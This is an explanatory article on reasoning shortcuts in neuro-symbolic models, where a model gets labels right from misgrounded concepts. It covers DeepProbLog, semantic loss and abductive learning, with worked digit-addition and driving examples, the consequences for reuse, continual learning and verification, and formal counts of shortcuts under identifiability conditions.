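# Reasoning shortcuts in neuro-symbolic models trained with logical constraints

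## What is a reasoning shortcut?

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic reasoning, which applies explicit rules. In a common design, a network identifies named properties of an input, such as the digits in an image or the objects in a street scene, and logical rules then derive an answer from those properties. A model has a reasoning shortcut when its answers are correct and agree with the rules, but the properties it uses to derive them stand for the wrong things. For example, a driving model may brake for every pedestrian but record each one as a red light.

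The fault doesn't hurt performance on the training task, since the car stops when it should. It matters because developers choose neuro-symbolic models largely for their readable inner symbols, which should explain decisions and carry over to new tasks. The symbols are less reliable for both purposes if they don't have their intended meanings.

### The parts of a neuro-symbolic predictor

Most research on reasoning shortcuts studies neuro-symbolic predictors, models that take an input x and output a label y that must agree with known constraints. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a July 2026 survey by Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research, describes the parts of these models using a simplified driving task. The input is a dashcam image and the label is either stop or go. A neural network, the concept extractor (f), maps the image to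 probabilities for three concepts: green light, red light and pedestrian. A concept is a discrete property of the input with a name that people understand. The prior knowledge (K) is a logical formula that relates concepts to labels, in this case that the car stops if and only if there is a red light or a pedestrian. The inference layer (β) applies K to the extractor's output and returns the label.

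Suppose the extractor assigns a probability of 0.9 to a red light, 0.2 to a pedestrian and 0.1 to a green light. If it treats the three as independent, the probability of neither a red light nor a pedestrian is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so a probabilistic inference layer returns "stop" with probability 0.92.

Training examples for such a model usually pair an image (x) with the right action (y) but don't include labels for concepts such as lights or pedestrians, because annotating every image for every concept is expensive. The missing labels would record the true concepts (g), which describe what is in the scene and determine the right action. The learned concepts (c) are the values that the extractor assigns.

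A symbol's grounding is the link between the symbol in the rules and what it stands for in the input. In ordinary logic programming, the programmer decides what a variable called red_light means. In a neuro-symbolic predictor, the programmer still writes the name into the rule, but training determines which images activate the variable. A rule that mentions red_light therefore does not by itself ground the symbol in red lights, though this is easy to miss because the name suggests otherwise.

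### What training on labels rewards

The usual reference case is DeepProbLog, a programming language in which neural networks supply the probabilities of logical statements. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *DeepProbLog*. In simplified form, it computes the probability of a label as

p(y | x; K) = Σ_c p(y | c; K) · p(c | x)

The sum runs over every possible combination of concept values c. The extractor gives each combination the probability p(c | x), and the rules K determine p(y | c; K). When each combination implies a single label, p(y | c; K) is 1 if c implies y and 0 otherwise, so the probability of a label is the total probability of the combinations that imply it. Training adjusts the extractor to raise the average log-probability of the labels in the data.

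In MNIST-Addition, the standard test task, the input is two images of handwritten digits and the label is their sum. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9, from (0, 9) to (9, 0). Given images of a 4 and a 5, the extractor gets a perfect score by putting all its probability on (4, 5), but it gets the same score by putting it all on (0, 9). *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that the likelihood reaches its maximum exactly when, for every training example, the extractor gives probability only to concept combinations that satisfy the rules together with the observed label. The true concepts meet this condition, but other concepts may meet it too.

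Repetition in the data can make shortcuts less likely. Handwritten 4s appear in many different sums, and if the extractor gives them all the same value, that value has to be consistent with every one of those sums. Whether this is enough to prevent shortcuts depends on which sums the data contain and how tightly the rules restrict the possible values.

DeepProbLog keeps the rules inside the model as a probabilistic layer. Other designs put them to work differently. The semantic loss, from *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017), turns them into a training penalty, which grows as the network gives less probability to concept combinations that fit the rules and the label. At test time the network then predicts the label on its own. *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020) replaces true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, so that the formula becomes a smooth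 function whose value training can push towards 1. (In that work "grounding" is a technical term for the mapping of symbols to numbers, a different sense from the one above.)

Abductive learning, which Dai, Xu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning*, works backwards from the label. If the network's concepts do not imply the correct label, a reasoning module searches for similar concept values that do, and those values become the targets for the next round of training. The method is modelled on Charles Bowditch's decipherment of Mayan numerals. Bowditch guessed a number for each unknown sign, checked the guesses against the calendar arithmetic on the tablets, and revised them when they did not fit. He settled on a reading that also fitted later passages of the same tablet. A training set may lack such additional evidence,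 and several revisions can then fit the label equally well. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) points out that training treats a wrong choice as correct, and later rounds can reinforce it.

All four designs reward concepts for fitting the label, and all four can learn reasoning shortcuts, though the details differ.

### Two examples

The smallest example in the survey by Marconato and colleagues has two training pairs: images of a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and images of a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. The extractor, which processes each image separately, may learn the intended digits, but it may also learn to read a 2 as 4, a 3 as 1, a 4 as 3 and a 5 as 6. The model would then add 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5, getting both labels right through correct arithmetic even though it misread every digit.

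Many other misreadings also fit the two examples. The value for a 4 can be any digit from 0 to 9, as long as the value for a 5 makes up the difference, and the value for a 3 can be anything from 0 to 5. This gives 60 possible assignments, 59 of them wrong. More sums would rule some of these out. For example, if the data also contained two 4s with the label 8, the 4 and the 5 would both have to take their correct values. Without such examples, the error stays hidden until the model is given a new combination. Given a 4 and a 2, the model above adds 3 and 4 and outputs 7 instead of 6.

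Trained networks do learn reasoning shortcuts. When Marconato and colleagues restricted the addition task to four digit pairs, with sums of 6, 10, 10 and 12, DeepProbLog learned wrong digits that still gave all four sums.

In the driving task, more examples of the same kind would not help. Either a red light or a pedestrian is enough to require a stop, so a model can swap the two concepts, or use one for both, and still predict every action correctly.

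| In the scene | Learned concepts, swapped | Learned concepts, merged | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | none | none | go |
| Red light only | pedestrian | red light | stop |
| Pedestrian only | red light | red light | stop |
| Both | both | red light | stop |

The rule doesn't involve green lights, so these four rows cover every relevant case. Even with thousands of training images for each row, the swapped and merged models fit the data exactly as well as the correct one. This shortcut arises because the rule's two conditions are interchangeable, whereas the digit shortcut arises from a gap in the data. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces reasoning shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints.

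### The definition and its neighbours

Informally, a reasoning shortcut occurs when a neuro-symbolic predictor attains accurate labels that comply with the prior knowledge but grounds its concepts incorrectly. (The formal definition requires the labels to reach the maximum training likelihood.) According to the survey by Marconato and colleagues, a shortcut requires both rules that allow the right label to follow from wrong concepts and a network flexible enough to learn the wrong mapping. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) describes the resulting concepts as "semantically wrong but logically indistinguishable from the correct one" when labels are the only supervision.

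Reasoning shortcuts can occur even when the labels are clean and the rules are complete and correct, unlike bad concepts caused by noisy labels or faulty rules. They also differ from bad concepts caused by poor optimisation. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, observe that better training or more examples can in principle remove any concept mapping that scores below the maximum. They reserve the term "reasoning shortcut" for mappings that already score the maximum.

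Machine learning researchers more often use "shortcut" for a spurious correlation, a feature of the input that happens to accompany the label. For example, a driving model might brake whenever the road is wet because most of the stops in its training data happened in rain. That model relies on the wrong part of the image, and it fails when weather and stopping are no longer correlated. A model that swaps pedestrians and red lights may respond to the right pixels but map them to the wrong symbols, and removing the bias towards rain from the data would not correct this. Marconato and colleagues found reasoning shortcuts in their experiments even with large, unbiased data sets.

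The phrase also has an older use in question answering. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, studied multi-hop questions, which should take more than one step to answer. For example, to find the award that Kasper Schmeichel's father won in 1992, a system should identify the father, Peter Schmeichel, and then look up the award. But none of the distractor documents supplied with the question described a similar award, so a system could find the answer by matching a few keywords. Jiang and Bansal sampled 50 questions with linked steps like these from the dataset HotpotQA and found such a shortcut in 26. When they added documents with decoy answers, a baseline model's exact-match score fell from 42.3 to 26.7 percent. That model had skipped a reasoning step, whereas a neuro-symbolic predictor with a reasoning shortcut may carry out every step its rules require but start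 from concepts that have the wrong meaning.

### History

Harnad (1990) raised the underlying question in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, which asks how symbols in a formal system could have meaning within the system, and not just for the people who interpret it. He compared this to learning Chinese from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary, where each unknown sign leads only to more unknown signs. He proposed grounding elementary symbols in perception, with neural networks as a candidate for learning the connection. Today's neuro-symbolic predictors resemble that proposal, although Harnad argued against a separate symbolic module of the kind they contain.

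The survey by Marconato and colleagues traces the first observations of reasoning shortcuts to the 2018 DeepProbLog paper. An extended version, *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), describes several. In one task, the network received three images of digits, the third being the sum of the first two, with no numeric labels. It quickly learned to classify every image as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0 satisfies the rule. An extra training term that rewarded varied outputs prevented this only when its weight was high enough. At a weight of 2 the network still collapsed, at 4 it sometimes found the right digits and sometimes wrong ones, and at 8 it consistently found the right ones.

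Another task in the same paper gave two networks an image of two coins and the label "same" or "different". Out of 100 runs, 11 reached the expected solution and 33 reached a logically equivalent one, for instance with heads and tails swapped. The other 56 runs did not solve the task, so they count as training failures rather than reasoning shortcuts. With ten additional examples that also labeled one coin as heads or tails, 92 percent of runs reached the expected solution.

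SATNet, a system that learns logical rules within a neural network, had a related problem with Sudoku puzzles presented as images. *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2023), first published in 2020, traced SATNet's success to digit labels that had leaked into training. Without them, accuracy was 0 percent. Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, restored full accuracy by adding a pre-training stage that needed no digit labels. The survey lists this work among the early observations of reasoning shortcuts, but the case fits the survey's own definition less closely, since SATNet got the answers wrong as well as the symbols.

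For some years researchers treated such results as minor, isolated problems. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) describes a loose consensus that prior knowledge ensures good concepts and that any bad ones are "learning artifacts". The term "reasoning shortcut" had appeared in its present sense a month earlier, in February 2023, in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, where Marconato and colleagues applied it to models that learn a sequence of tasks. Later that year, *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* gave the first systematic formal treatment and tied the problem to four factors: the rules, the data, the training objective and the extractor's architecture.

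The July 2026 survey relates reasoning shortcuts to Harnad's distinction between discrimination, the ability to tell things apart, and identification, the ability to name each kind of thing correctly. A model with a reasoning shortcut discriminates as well as its task requires but fails to identify. The swapped driving model always tells pedestrians from red lights but misnames both. The merged model can't tell them apart, because its task never required it to.

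## What goes wrong when misgrounded concepts meet new data or new tasks?

A reasoning shortcut does no harm as long as new data resemble the training data and people use only the model's labels. Marconato and colleagues note in their survey that the labels stay accurate in this case. The labels also comply with the rules, because an inference layer like DeepProbLog's returns only labels that fit the concepts it receives.

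However, complying with the rules protects less than it seems to, because the rules tie the label to the learned concepts, not to the scene. If the model sets the pedestrian concept to false while someone is crossing the road, the car can drive on without violating a rule about pedestrians.

A model can predict labels accurately while getting almost every concept wrong. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of model to add digits using 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with only even digits and eight with only odd ones. On test data, the F1 score for the sums (a measure that combines precision and recall, here out of 100) was 85.1 for DeepProbLog, 98.1 for Logic Tensor Networks and 99.3 for the semantic loss. For the digits themselves, no model scored above 0.3. Random guessing would score about 10, so scores this low suggest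 that the models misread the digits consistently rather than at random.

On real dashcam images, with 21 concepts and four possible actions, DeepProbLog scored 71.4 for actions and 39.4 for concepts. When it was also trained on concept labels, the concept score rose to 60.5 and the action score fell to 68.2. A developer who compared the two models on actions alone would pick the one with the lower concept score. Neither model predicts the actions perfectly, so ordinary errors probably explain part of the low concept scores.

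### New combinations of familiar concepts

In *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, Marconato and colleagues followed the four-sum task described earlier (0 + 6, 4 + 6, 2 + 8 and 4 + 8) with a second stage that trained DeepProbLog on all sums of odd digits. The models often learned to read 0 as 5, 2 as 7, 4 as 9, 6 as 1 and 8 as 3. The four training sums still come out right because each pairs a digit read five too high with one read five too low.

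When a pair has one even and one odd digit, no second error cancels the first. Given a 4 and a 1, the model reads the 4 as a 9 and outputs 10 instead of 5. If the model reads the odd digits correctly, only two of the 36 unseen pairs still give the right sum, 0 + 8 and 2 + 6. Its accuracy on new pairs would then be about 6 percent if all of them are equally common.

The measured results are close to this. The model with the best accuracy on familiar sums got 82.1 percent of them right, but only 5.0 percent of the new ones. It identified 49.4 percent of the digits in the familiar test data, about what one would expect if it read odd digits correctly and even digits wrongly. It had received digit labels for 10 percent of its training examples, but it stopped reading even digits correctly as it learned the odd ones. Without any digit labels, eight training methods scored between 3.0 and 12.9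 percent on new sums. Those models also got only 36 to 62 percent of familiar sums right, so shortcuts alone don't explain their failures.

### New rules for old concepts

A change of rules can expose a shortcut even if the images stay the same. The standard example, from *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, is an autonomous ambulance. A developer reuses the driving model's concept extractor with a new rule that lets the vehicle pass a red light in an emergency, as long as no pedestrian is on the road.

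Suppose the extractor records pedestrians as red lights. When someone steps into the road during an emergency, the inference layer receives "red light" and "no pedestrian". The new rule permits the ambulance to proceed, so it drives on. The extractor has not changed, and the inference from its output is valid. Testing on the original driving task, however extensive, would not have revealed the danger.

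In the driving example, an extractor that labels both pedestrians and red lights as "red light" would handle real red lights correctly but endanger pedestrians. One that swaps the two labels would also endanger pedestrians, and it would make the ambulance wait at red lights it is allowed to pass.

A model that reads 4 as 9 and 6 as 1 still gets the correct sum, 10. But if a developer reuses its digit concepts for multiplication, it will give 9 instead of 24 as the product of 4 and 6.

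### Tasks that arrive in sequence

In continual learning, a model learns one task after another and should still be able to solve the earlier ones. The usual difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data overwrites what the network learned before. A common defence is rehearsal, which means storing a few old examples and mixing them into later training. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested whether rehearsal and fixed rules together were enough.

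Logical constraints helped greatly on a digit addition task designed to rule out shortcuts. The task had nine stages, each with two consecutive sums, from 0 and 1 up to 16 and 17. After the last stage, DeepProbLog got 6.9 percent of sums right across all nine stages without replaying old examples, and 68.3 percent with a method that replays them along with the earlier model's outputs. With the same method, a neural model that had to learn addition reached only 18.6 percent, even though it had digit labels for 10 percent of its examples. DeepProbLog's digit recognition can get worse as it trains on new stages, but its addition rule is fixed.

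A second benchmark, CLE4EVR, did allow shortcuts. Each image shows two objects, and the model must determine whether they have the same colour, the same shape, both or neither. There are five tasks, each with two colours and two shapes that appear in no other task. A model can therefore learn two colour values for red and gray objects, and then reuse those values for green and blue objects. Replaying old images doesn't correct this, because they never show a red object next to a green one.

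Marconato and colleagues then tested the models on 300 images with new combinations of the training objects. The two objects in each image differed in both colour and shape. The table compares DER++, which replays old examples along with their labels and the earlier model's outputs, with COOL, the study's own method.

| Method | Images with concept labels | Label accuracy, familiar | Concept accuracy, familiar | Label accuracy, new combinations |
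|---|---|---|---|---|
| DER++ | none | 85.5% | 11.1% | 23.2% |
| COOL | none | 70.7% | 8.5% | 25.6% |
| DER++ | 10% | 81.3% | 20.1% | 28.4% |
| COOL | 1% | 83.2% | 85.9% | 91.1% |

The first and last rows have nearly the same label accuracy on familiar data, but they differ by 68 percentage points on new combinations. The lower scores are close to 25 percent, which is what a model would get if it had reduced ten colours to two values and ten shapes to two. It would see a difference in colour half the time and a difference in shape half the time. (Guessing among the four answers would also give 25 percent.)

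COOL rehearses concepts as well as labels. For each stored example, it keeps the concept probabilities q(c) that the earlier model assigned, and adds a penalty to the training loss:

α · KL(p(c | x) ‖ q(c)) − β · log p(y | x; K)

The first term grows as the current concept probabilities move away from the stored ones, and the second penalises wrong labels. The weights α and β balance the two terms. A theorem in the study supports this design by showing that a new model's average loss over all tasks stays low if the old model did well on past tasks, the new model does well on the current one, and their concept probabilities are close.

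But rehearsal preserves wrong concepts as readily as right ones. Without concept labels, COOL did no better than the other methods on new combinations. It needed labels for about 12 images per task to start with the right concepts. Marconato and colleagues built CLE4EVR to contain shortcuts, so the results on it show how much damage shortcuts can do, but not how often they occur in practice.

### Explanations and proofs

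A shortcut can make an explanation false even when the decision is right. If a pedestrian is on the road and the driving model stops, its explanation may be a red light that isn't there. An engineer who trusted that explanation would look for the cause of the stop in the wrong part of the scene.

Formal verification faces a similar problem. A verifier translates a model into logic and tries to prove that it satisfies a specification. In neuro-symbolic verification, the specification uses concepts such as "pedestrian", which are defined by a trained extractor, possibly from a third party. Suppose the specification requires the ambulance to stop whenever a pedestrian is on the road. If the extractor swaps pedestrians and red lights, the verifier can prove that the ambulance stops whenever the pedestrian concept is true. The proof would be valid, but it would only establish that the ambulance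 stops for red lights, and the ambulance could still hit someone.

*MARS* (DeLong, Gadiya and colleagues, 2024) reports misleading explanations in drug discovery. Its agent searches a network of 300 drugs, 9,301 proteins and 86 biological processes, starting at a drug and following links until it reaches a process the drug might affect. The path should explain how the drug works, for instance by activating one protein that interacts with another. The agent earns a reward for reaching a correct process, plus a bonus if its path matches one of the rules for plausible mechanisms.

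Most of the agent's paths ignored the rules and went through a second drug instead, an approach that assumes two drugs with one effect in common probably share another. This can give the right answer, but it doesn't describe a mechanism and is little use for a new compound with no recorded effects. When DeLong and colleagues shuffled the links while keeping the number at each node, accuracy barely changed, so the predictions depended mostly on how many links each node had.

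An older system, PoLo, showed how convincing such an explanation can be. Its most common path linked a drug to a disease through another drug with the same side effect. One of PoLo's rules described this path, which seemed to confirm that the rules guided the search. But when DeLong and colleagues removed that rule, PoLo was just as accurate and still used the path most often.

After the protein links were thinned out, the best version of MARS relied much more on its rules. It also recovered the documented mechanism for all 33 test-set drug–process pairs that had one.

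This is a looser sense of "reasoning shortcut" than the one in the driving example. The agent bypassed the rules but didn't misread any concepts, because the nodes in the network have fixed meanings. DeLong and colleagues also point out that they cannot tell whether every path through a second drug is a shortcut, whereas a misread digit is plainly wrong.

### Rewards as the only supervision

Reinforcement learning, which uses rewards in place of labels, can also produce shortcuts. Some tasks depend on what an agent has done earlier, which the current image may not show. A reward machine handles this with a finite set of states that record progress and determine the reward. It normally needs a function that identifies the relevant event in each observation. *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) replaced that function with a neural network, which can learn from sequences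 of images and rewards without event labels.

Umili and colleagues give the example of a grid world in which an agent must visit a pickaxe, a patch of lava and a door in any order. Because the order doesn't matter, the network can assign the three names in any of six ways, five of them wrong, and predict the same rewards for every possible route. They call these shortcuts "unremovable" because they depend on the structure of the task and would remain even if the agent observed everything that could happen. Their algorithm finds such shortcuts from the task specification alone.

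Swapping the names for the pickaxe and the lava does not hurt the agent's performance in this task. But if a developer reused the network in a task where the agent must fetch the pickaxe and avoid the lava, an agent with the names swapped would walk into the lava. Umili and colleagues worked on single tasks, so this harm is inferred from the symmetry of the task rather than measured.

### Is correct grounding enough?

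Correct concepts would prevent the failures in the driving and digit examples. In an appendix to the continual-learning study, Marconato and colleagues argue that the true concepts, combined with correct rules, give the right label in every task the model could receive. In *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, Shahid and Rothe (2026) tested the broader assumption that a model that can recognise symbols can also reason with them in new situations.

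Two models were trained on images of logic puzzles such as Sudoku. The baseline produced the whole solution in one step. The proposed model, an extension of Logic Tensor Networks, started from an initial guess and revised it repeatedly to satisfy the rules, with feedback on every revision. Both recognised about 95 percent of the digits they had trained on. The table shows the share of puzzles each solved under three kinds of change.

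| Change at test time | One-step model | Iterative model |
|---|---|---|
| Digits 5–9 after training on 0–4 | 8% | 62% |
| Arithmetic rules added to Sudoku's rule | 22% | 52% |
| Hard puzzles after training on easier ones | 4% | 36% |

Shahid and Rothe conclude that grounding is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of generalisation. Their comparison supports only part of this conclusion, because the one-step model they call "grounding-only" was trained on complete puzzle solutions and differs from the iterative model in both architecture and training objective.

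The first row also gives little evidence about correct grounding, since neither model could name the unseen digits. The iterative model could still tell them apart, and Sudoku's rule requires only that the digits in a row, column or box differ. In Harnad's terms, that rule requires discrimination but not identification.

More direct evidence comes from a third model, which Shahid and Rothe gave the correct symbols so that it had to learn only the reasoning. It scored 0.45 for satisfying the puzzles' constraints, compared with 0.76 for the model that learned both the symbols and the reasoning from images, and it solved an average of eight fewer puzzles out of 50. They suggest that practice with uncertain perceptions made that model's reasoning more robust.

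These results apply to models that have to learn how to reason. DeepProbLog applies its rules exactly, so if it identifies the digits correctly, its sums are correct even for pairs it has never seen. A model that learns its inference procedure can fail on a new task even with perfect concepts, so developers need to test its reasoning separately from its grounding.

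## When do the labels and the rules fix the meaning of the concepts?

The number of possible reasoning shortcuts ranges from zero to millions, depending on the task. It is determined by which combinations of concepts share a label, which combinations occur in the training data, and which misreadings the training process and the network allow. For small tasks, a reader can count the shortcuts by hand.

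The question is one of identifiability, that is, whether every model that fits the data perfectly has the right concepts. The analysis assumes unlimited data, so a small sample cannot be the reason for a wrong concept. (Guarantees for finite samples are a separate matter.)

### Where the data come from

In the standard account, each training example starts with a combination of true concepts g, such as "pedestrian, no red light, no green light". The image x shows these concepts along with details that don't affect the label, such as the weather or a person's handwriting. The label y follows from g through the rules.

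In their survey, Marconato and colleagues set out three assumptions about this process. Completeness means that the concepts capture everything in the image that matters for the label, and that the labels are consistent with the rules. Extrapolability means that each image determines its true concepts, so a good enough network could recover them with certainty. Determinism means that each combination of concepts has exactly one label, as each pair of digits has exactly one sum.

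The rules are fixed and correct, so the inference layer β returns the right label whenever it receives the true concepts with certainty. However, the concept extractor f may not find those concepts.

### From images to concept combinations

There are endlessly many possible images but only a limited number of concept combinations, so it is easier to study errors at the level of concepts. The concept remapping α does this. For each true combination g, it averages the extractor's output over all images that show g:

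α(g) = average of f(x) over the images x with true concepts g

If the extractor reads every image with only a pedestrian as "red light only", then α maps "pedestrian only" to "red light only". For a correct extractor, α is the identity map, so α(g) = g for every combination.

A remapping α is deterministic if it sends each true combination to one learned combination with probability 1. The probabilities in α are averages over images, and an average of probabilities equals 1 only if they all equal 1, so a deterministic α also determines the extractor's output on practically every image. Counting the maps between concept combinations therefore also counts the corresponding extractors.

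The formal definition of a reasoning shortcut has three conditions. The remapping α differs from the identity, the network is able to learn an extractor that produces it, and

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the support

where the support is the set of true combinations that occur in the training data. The last condition leaves combinations outside the support unconstrained. A model that reads every training image correctly therefore still has a shortcut, by this definition, if it misreads a combination it has never seen.

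### Why shared labels leave the concepts open

Suppose two different combinations of concepts, c and c′, have the same label. If we change an extractor that reads every image correctly so that it outputs c′ whenever the image shows c, the inference layer still returns the same label. The likelihood doesn't change, but the concepts are now wrong for those images.

This argument applies to any network flexible enough to make the change. Such a network can avoid shortcuts only if every combination has its own label. This is impossible when there are more combinations than labels, as in digit addition, which has 100 pairs of digits but only 19 possible sums.

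### Counting the shortcuts

In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato and colleagues turned this argument into a count. Under the three assumptions, the number of deterministic shortcuts is

Σ_α 1{β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the support} − 1

The sum runs over every deterministic map α that the network can learn. The term 1{...} equals 1 if the map gives the right label throughout the support and 0 otherwise. Subtracting 1 excludes the identity map, which always gives the right labels. The task allows deterministic shortcuts whenever the result is above zero.

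The sum becomes a product if the data contain every combination and the network can learn any map. If n combinations share a label, a map can send each of them to any of the n without changing the label, which gives nⁿ possibilities. Multiplying these numbers across labels gives the total number of maps that fit the data.

The exclusive or (XOR) of two bits is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. A model could map each of the four combinations of bits to any of the four, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible maps. The combinations (0, 0) and (1, 1) share the label 0, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) share the label 1, so 2² × 2² = 16 maps fit the labels. One of these maps every combination correctly, and the other 15 are shortcuts. For example, one shortcut maps (1, 1) to (0, 0) and (1, 0) to (0, 1), but maps the other two combinations correctly.

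Now suppose the learned value of each bit can depend only on that bit. Each bit then has four possible maps: keep it, flip it, always output 0 or always output 1. A constant output fails because changing one bit should always change the label. Flipping only one bit makes every label wrong, but flipping both leaves every label right, so the double flip is the only remaining shortcut. More examples could not remove it because the data already contain every combination.

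A slightly stricter driving rule than before lets the car go only if there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian. One of the eight concept combinations then means "go" and the other seven mean "stop". This gives 1¹ × 7⁷ = 823,543 maps that fit, and all but one are shortcuts. The shortcuts include the map that swaps pedestrians and red lights and the map that merges them.

Only one combination gives "go", so every model that fits the data must read the "go" scenes correctly. It can only confuse scenes where the car stops with one another. The earlier rule, which left out green lights, had two combinations for "go" and six for "stop", so 2² × 6⁶ = 186,624 maps fit. The stricter rule allows more shortcuts because it moves a combination from "go", the smaller group, to "stop", the larger one.

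The number of maps that fit the rules grows quickly in realistic tasks. For the dashcam data set with 21 concepts, Marconato and colleagues calculated that 7⁷ × 280²⁸⁰ maps, a 692-digit number, fit the rules for moving forward and stopping.

### Four causes

The count depends on the rules, the support, the training objective and the extractor. The table shows how many maps fit in five small tasks when the data contain every combination. The middle column adds a training objective that keeps different combinations apart, and the last column restricts the extractor. Each number includes the correct map, so a 1 means there are no deterministic shortcuts.

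| Rule | Any map | No two combinations merged | Separate map for each concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2C₁ + C₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C₁ or C₂ | 27 | 6 | 1 |
| XOR of two bits | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| XOR of three bits | 65,536 | 576 | 4 |
| Driving, go only on green | 823,543 | 5,040 | 1 |

The first two rows use the same inputs and the same two binary concepts, and differ only in the rule. With the rule 2C₁ + C₂, the four combinations have the labels 0, 1, 2 and 3, so each label identifies one combination. With the rule "C₁ or C₂", three combinations share the label 1, so 3³ = 27 maps fit the labels.

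**Support.** Each combination in the training data adds a condition α must meet. If (1, 1) is missing from the data for two-bit XOR, α can send it to any of the four combinations, so the number of maps that fit rises from 16 to 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32.

The digit example with two training pairs, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, had 60 possible readings. A third pair, 5 + 5 = 10, forces the model to read a 5 as 5, and therefore a 4 as 4. That leaves six readings, which differ only in the values of 3 and 2. A fourth pair, 3 + 5 = 8, forces the model to read a 3 as 3, and therefore a 2 as 2. Only the correct reading of these four digits is left. The other six digits remain unconstrained because they never appear in the training pairs.

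More examples help only if they add new conditions. The task with eight pairs of even digits and eight pairs of odd digits covers all ten digits, but it still allows shortcuts. Once the model has chosen a value a for the digit 4, the sums force it to read 6 as 10 − a, 0 as a − 4, 8 as 12 − a and 2 as a − 2. All of these are digits when a is between 4 and 9, which gives six readings. The odd digits also have six, for a total of 36. (Marconato and colleagues give seven for each half, but their equations have only six solutions between 0 and 9.)

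Training can include objectives besides matching the labels. A common one is a reconstruction loss, which requires a second network to rebuild the image from the learned concepts and a description of the image's style. If the extractor reads both 2 and 5 as 4, the second network has no way to determine which digit to draw.

Ideally, reconstruction rules out every map that merges two combinations. A group of n combinations with the same label then allows n! maps instead of nⁿ, because no two can map to the same combination. In the driving example, this reduces the number of maps from 7⁷ = 823,543 to 7! = 5,040. The map that swaps pedestrians and red lights is still allowed, because it loses no information.

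**Extractor.** The count includes only maps that the network can learn, so restricting the network can remove shortcuts. In digit addition with all 100 pairs, about 5 × 10⁷⁸ maps give the right sums if the network reads both images together. If it applies the same digit reader to each image, only the correct map does. Two copies of a digit d must add up to 2d, so the reader has to give d its true value.

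Using the same reader for every concept can matter as much as reading each concept separately. In three-bit XOR, a model with a different reader for each bit can flip any two bits without changing the label. These three possible flips and the correct reading make up the 4 in the table. A shared reader has to flip all three bits or none, and flipping all three gives the wrong label.

Restricting the extractor is harder in driving. If each concept has its own map, the red-light output depends only on red lights, which is already much of what correct grounding requires. Cropping each object and classifying it separately doesn't guarantee this, because the network can still classify a cropped pedestrian as a red light.

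Marconato and colleagues tested how the extractor affects shortcuts in three-bit XOR and digit addition, with every combination in the training data. For each of three methods, they trained models until 30 fitted the labels almost perfectly. The table shows how many of those models had shortcuts when a single network processed all the concepts.

| Method | Three-bit XOR | Digit addition |
|---|---|---|
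| DeepProbLog | 100% | 96.7% |
| Semantic loss | 100% | 82.9% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 100% | 100% |

When the extractor processed each concept separately, none of the models had shortcuts, as the count predicts. If training picked a map at random from the 5 × 10⁷⁸ that fit addition, it would almost never pick the right one, yet about 17 percent of the models trained with the semantic loss learned it. Training evidently makes some maps more likely than others, and the count doesn't measure this, so it can't be read as a probability.

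### Mixtures of shortcuts

A model can mix different readings. Given an image of a pedestrian, it might assign a probability of 0.5 to "pedestrian only" and 0.5 to "red light only". Or it might classify half of such images as "pedestrian only" and the other half as "red light only". Both models have the same α, which is a mixture of deterministic maps.

In DeepProbLog, if two readings both give the right label with probability 1, any mixture of them does too. A single deterministic shortcut can therefore be mixed with the correct map in infinitely many proportions. (Some of these mixtures are out of reach for versions of DeepProbLog that predict each concept independently.)

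This raises the question of whether a mixture could fit the data when no deterministic shortcut does. In DeepProbLog it can't, because any probability on a combination with the wrong label takes probability away from the right one. Other inference layers need an explicit condition, which Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, call extremality. For any two combinations c and c′ that imply different labels, and any λ strictly between 0 and 1, it requires that

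max_y β(λc + (1 − λ)c′)_y < max(max_y β(c)_y, max_y β(c′)_y)

Here λc + (1 − λ)c′ is a prediction that gives probability λ to c and the rest to c′, and the subscript y denotes the probability of label y. A model that splits its probability between two combinations with different labels must be less certain of its label. For example, the digits (0, 1) sum to 1 and (0, 2) sum to 2. If DeepProbLog gives each pair a probability of 0.5, neither sum has a probability above 0.5.

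An inference layer that considered only the most probable combination would violate extremality. It could receive the true concepts with a probability of 0.6 and wrong ones with 0.4, and still return the right label with certainty. Training on labels alone would then never raise the 0.6 to 1. The inequality has to be strict to exclude such a layer. The main text of the 2025 paper allows the two sides to be equal, but the proof uses the strict version.

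The survey reports that extremality holds for DeepProbLog and the semantic loss, and for Logic Tensor Networks with suitable fuzzy operators.

### When zero means none

Bortolotti and colleagues proved that if extremality holds and there are no deterministic shortcuts, there are no shortcuts of any kind, so every model that reaches the maximum likelihood has the right concepts. They proved this for models that also learn their rules, and fixed rules are a special case.

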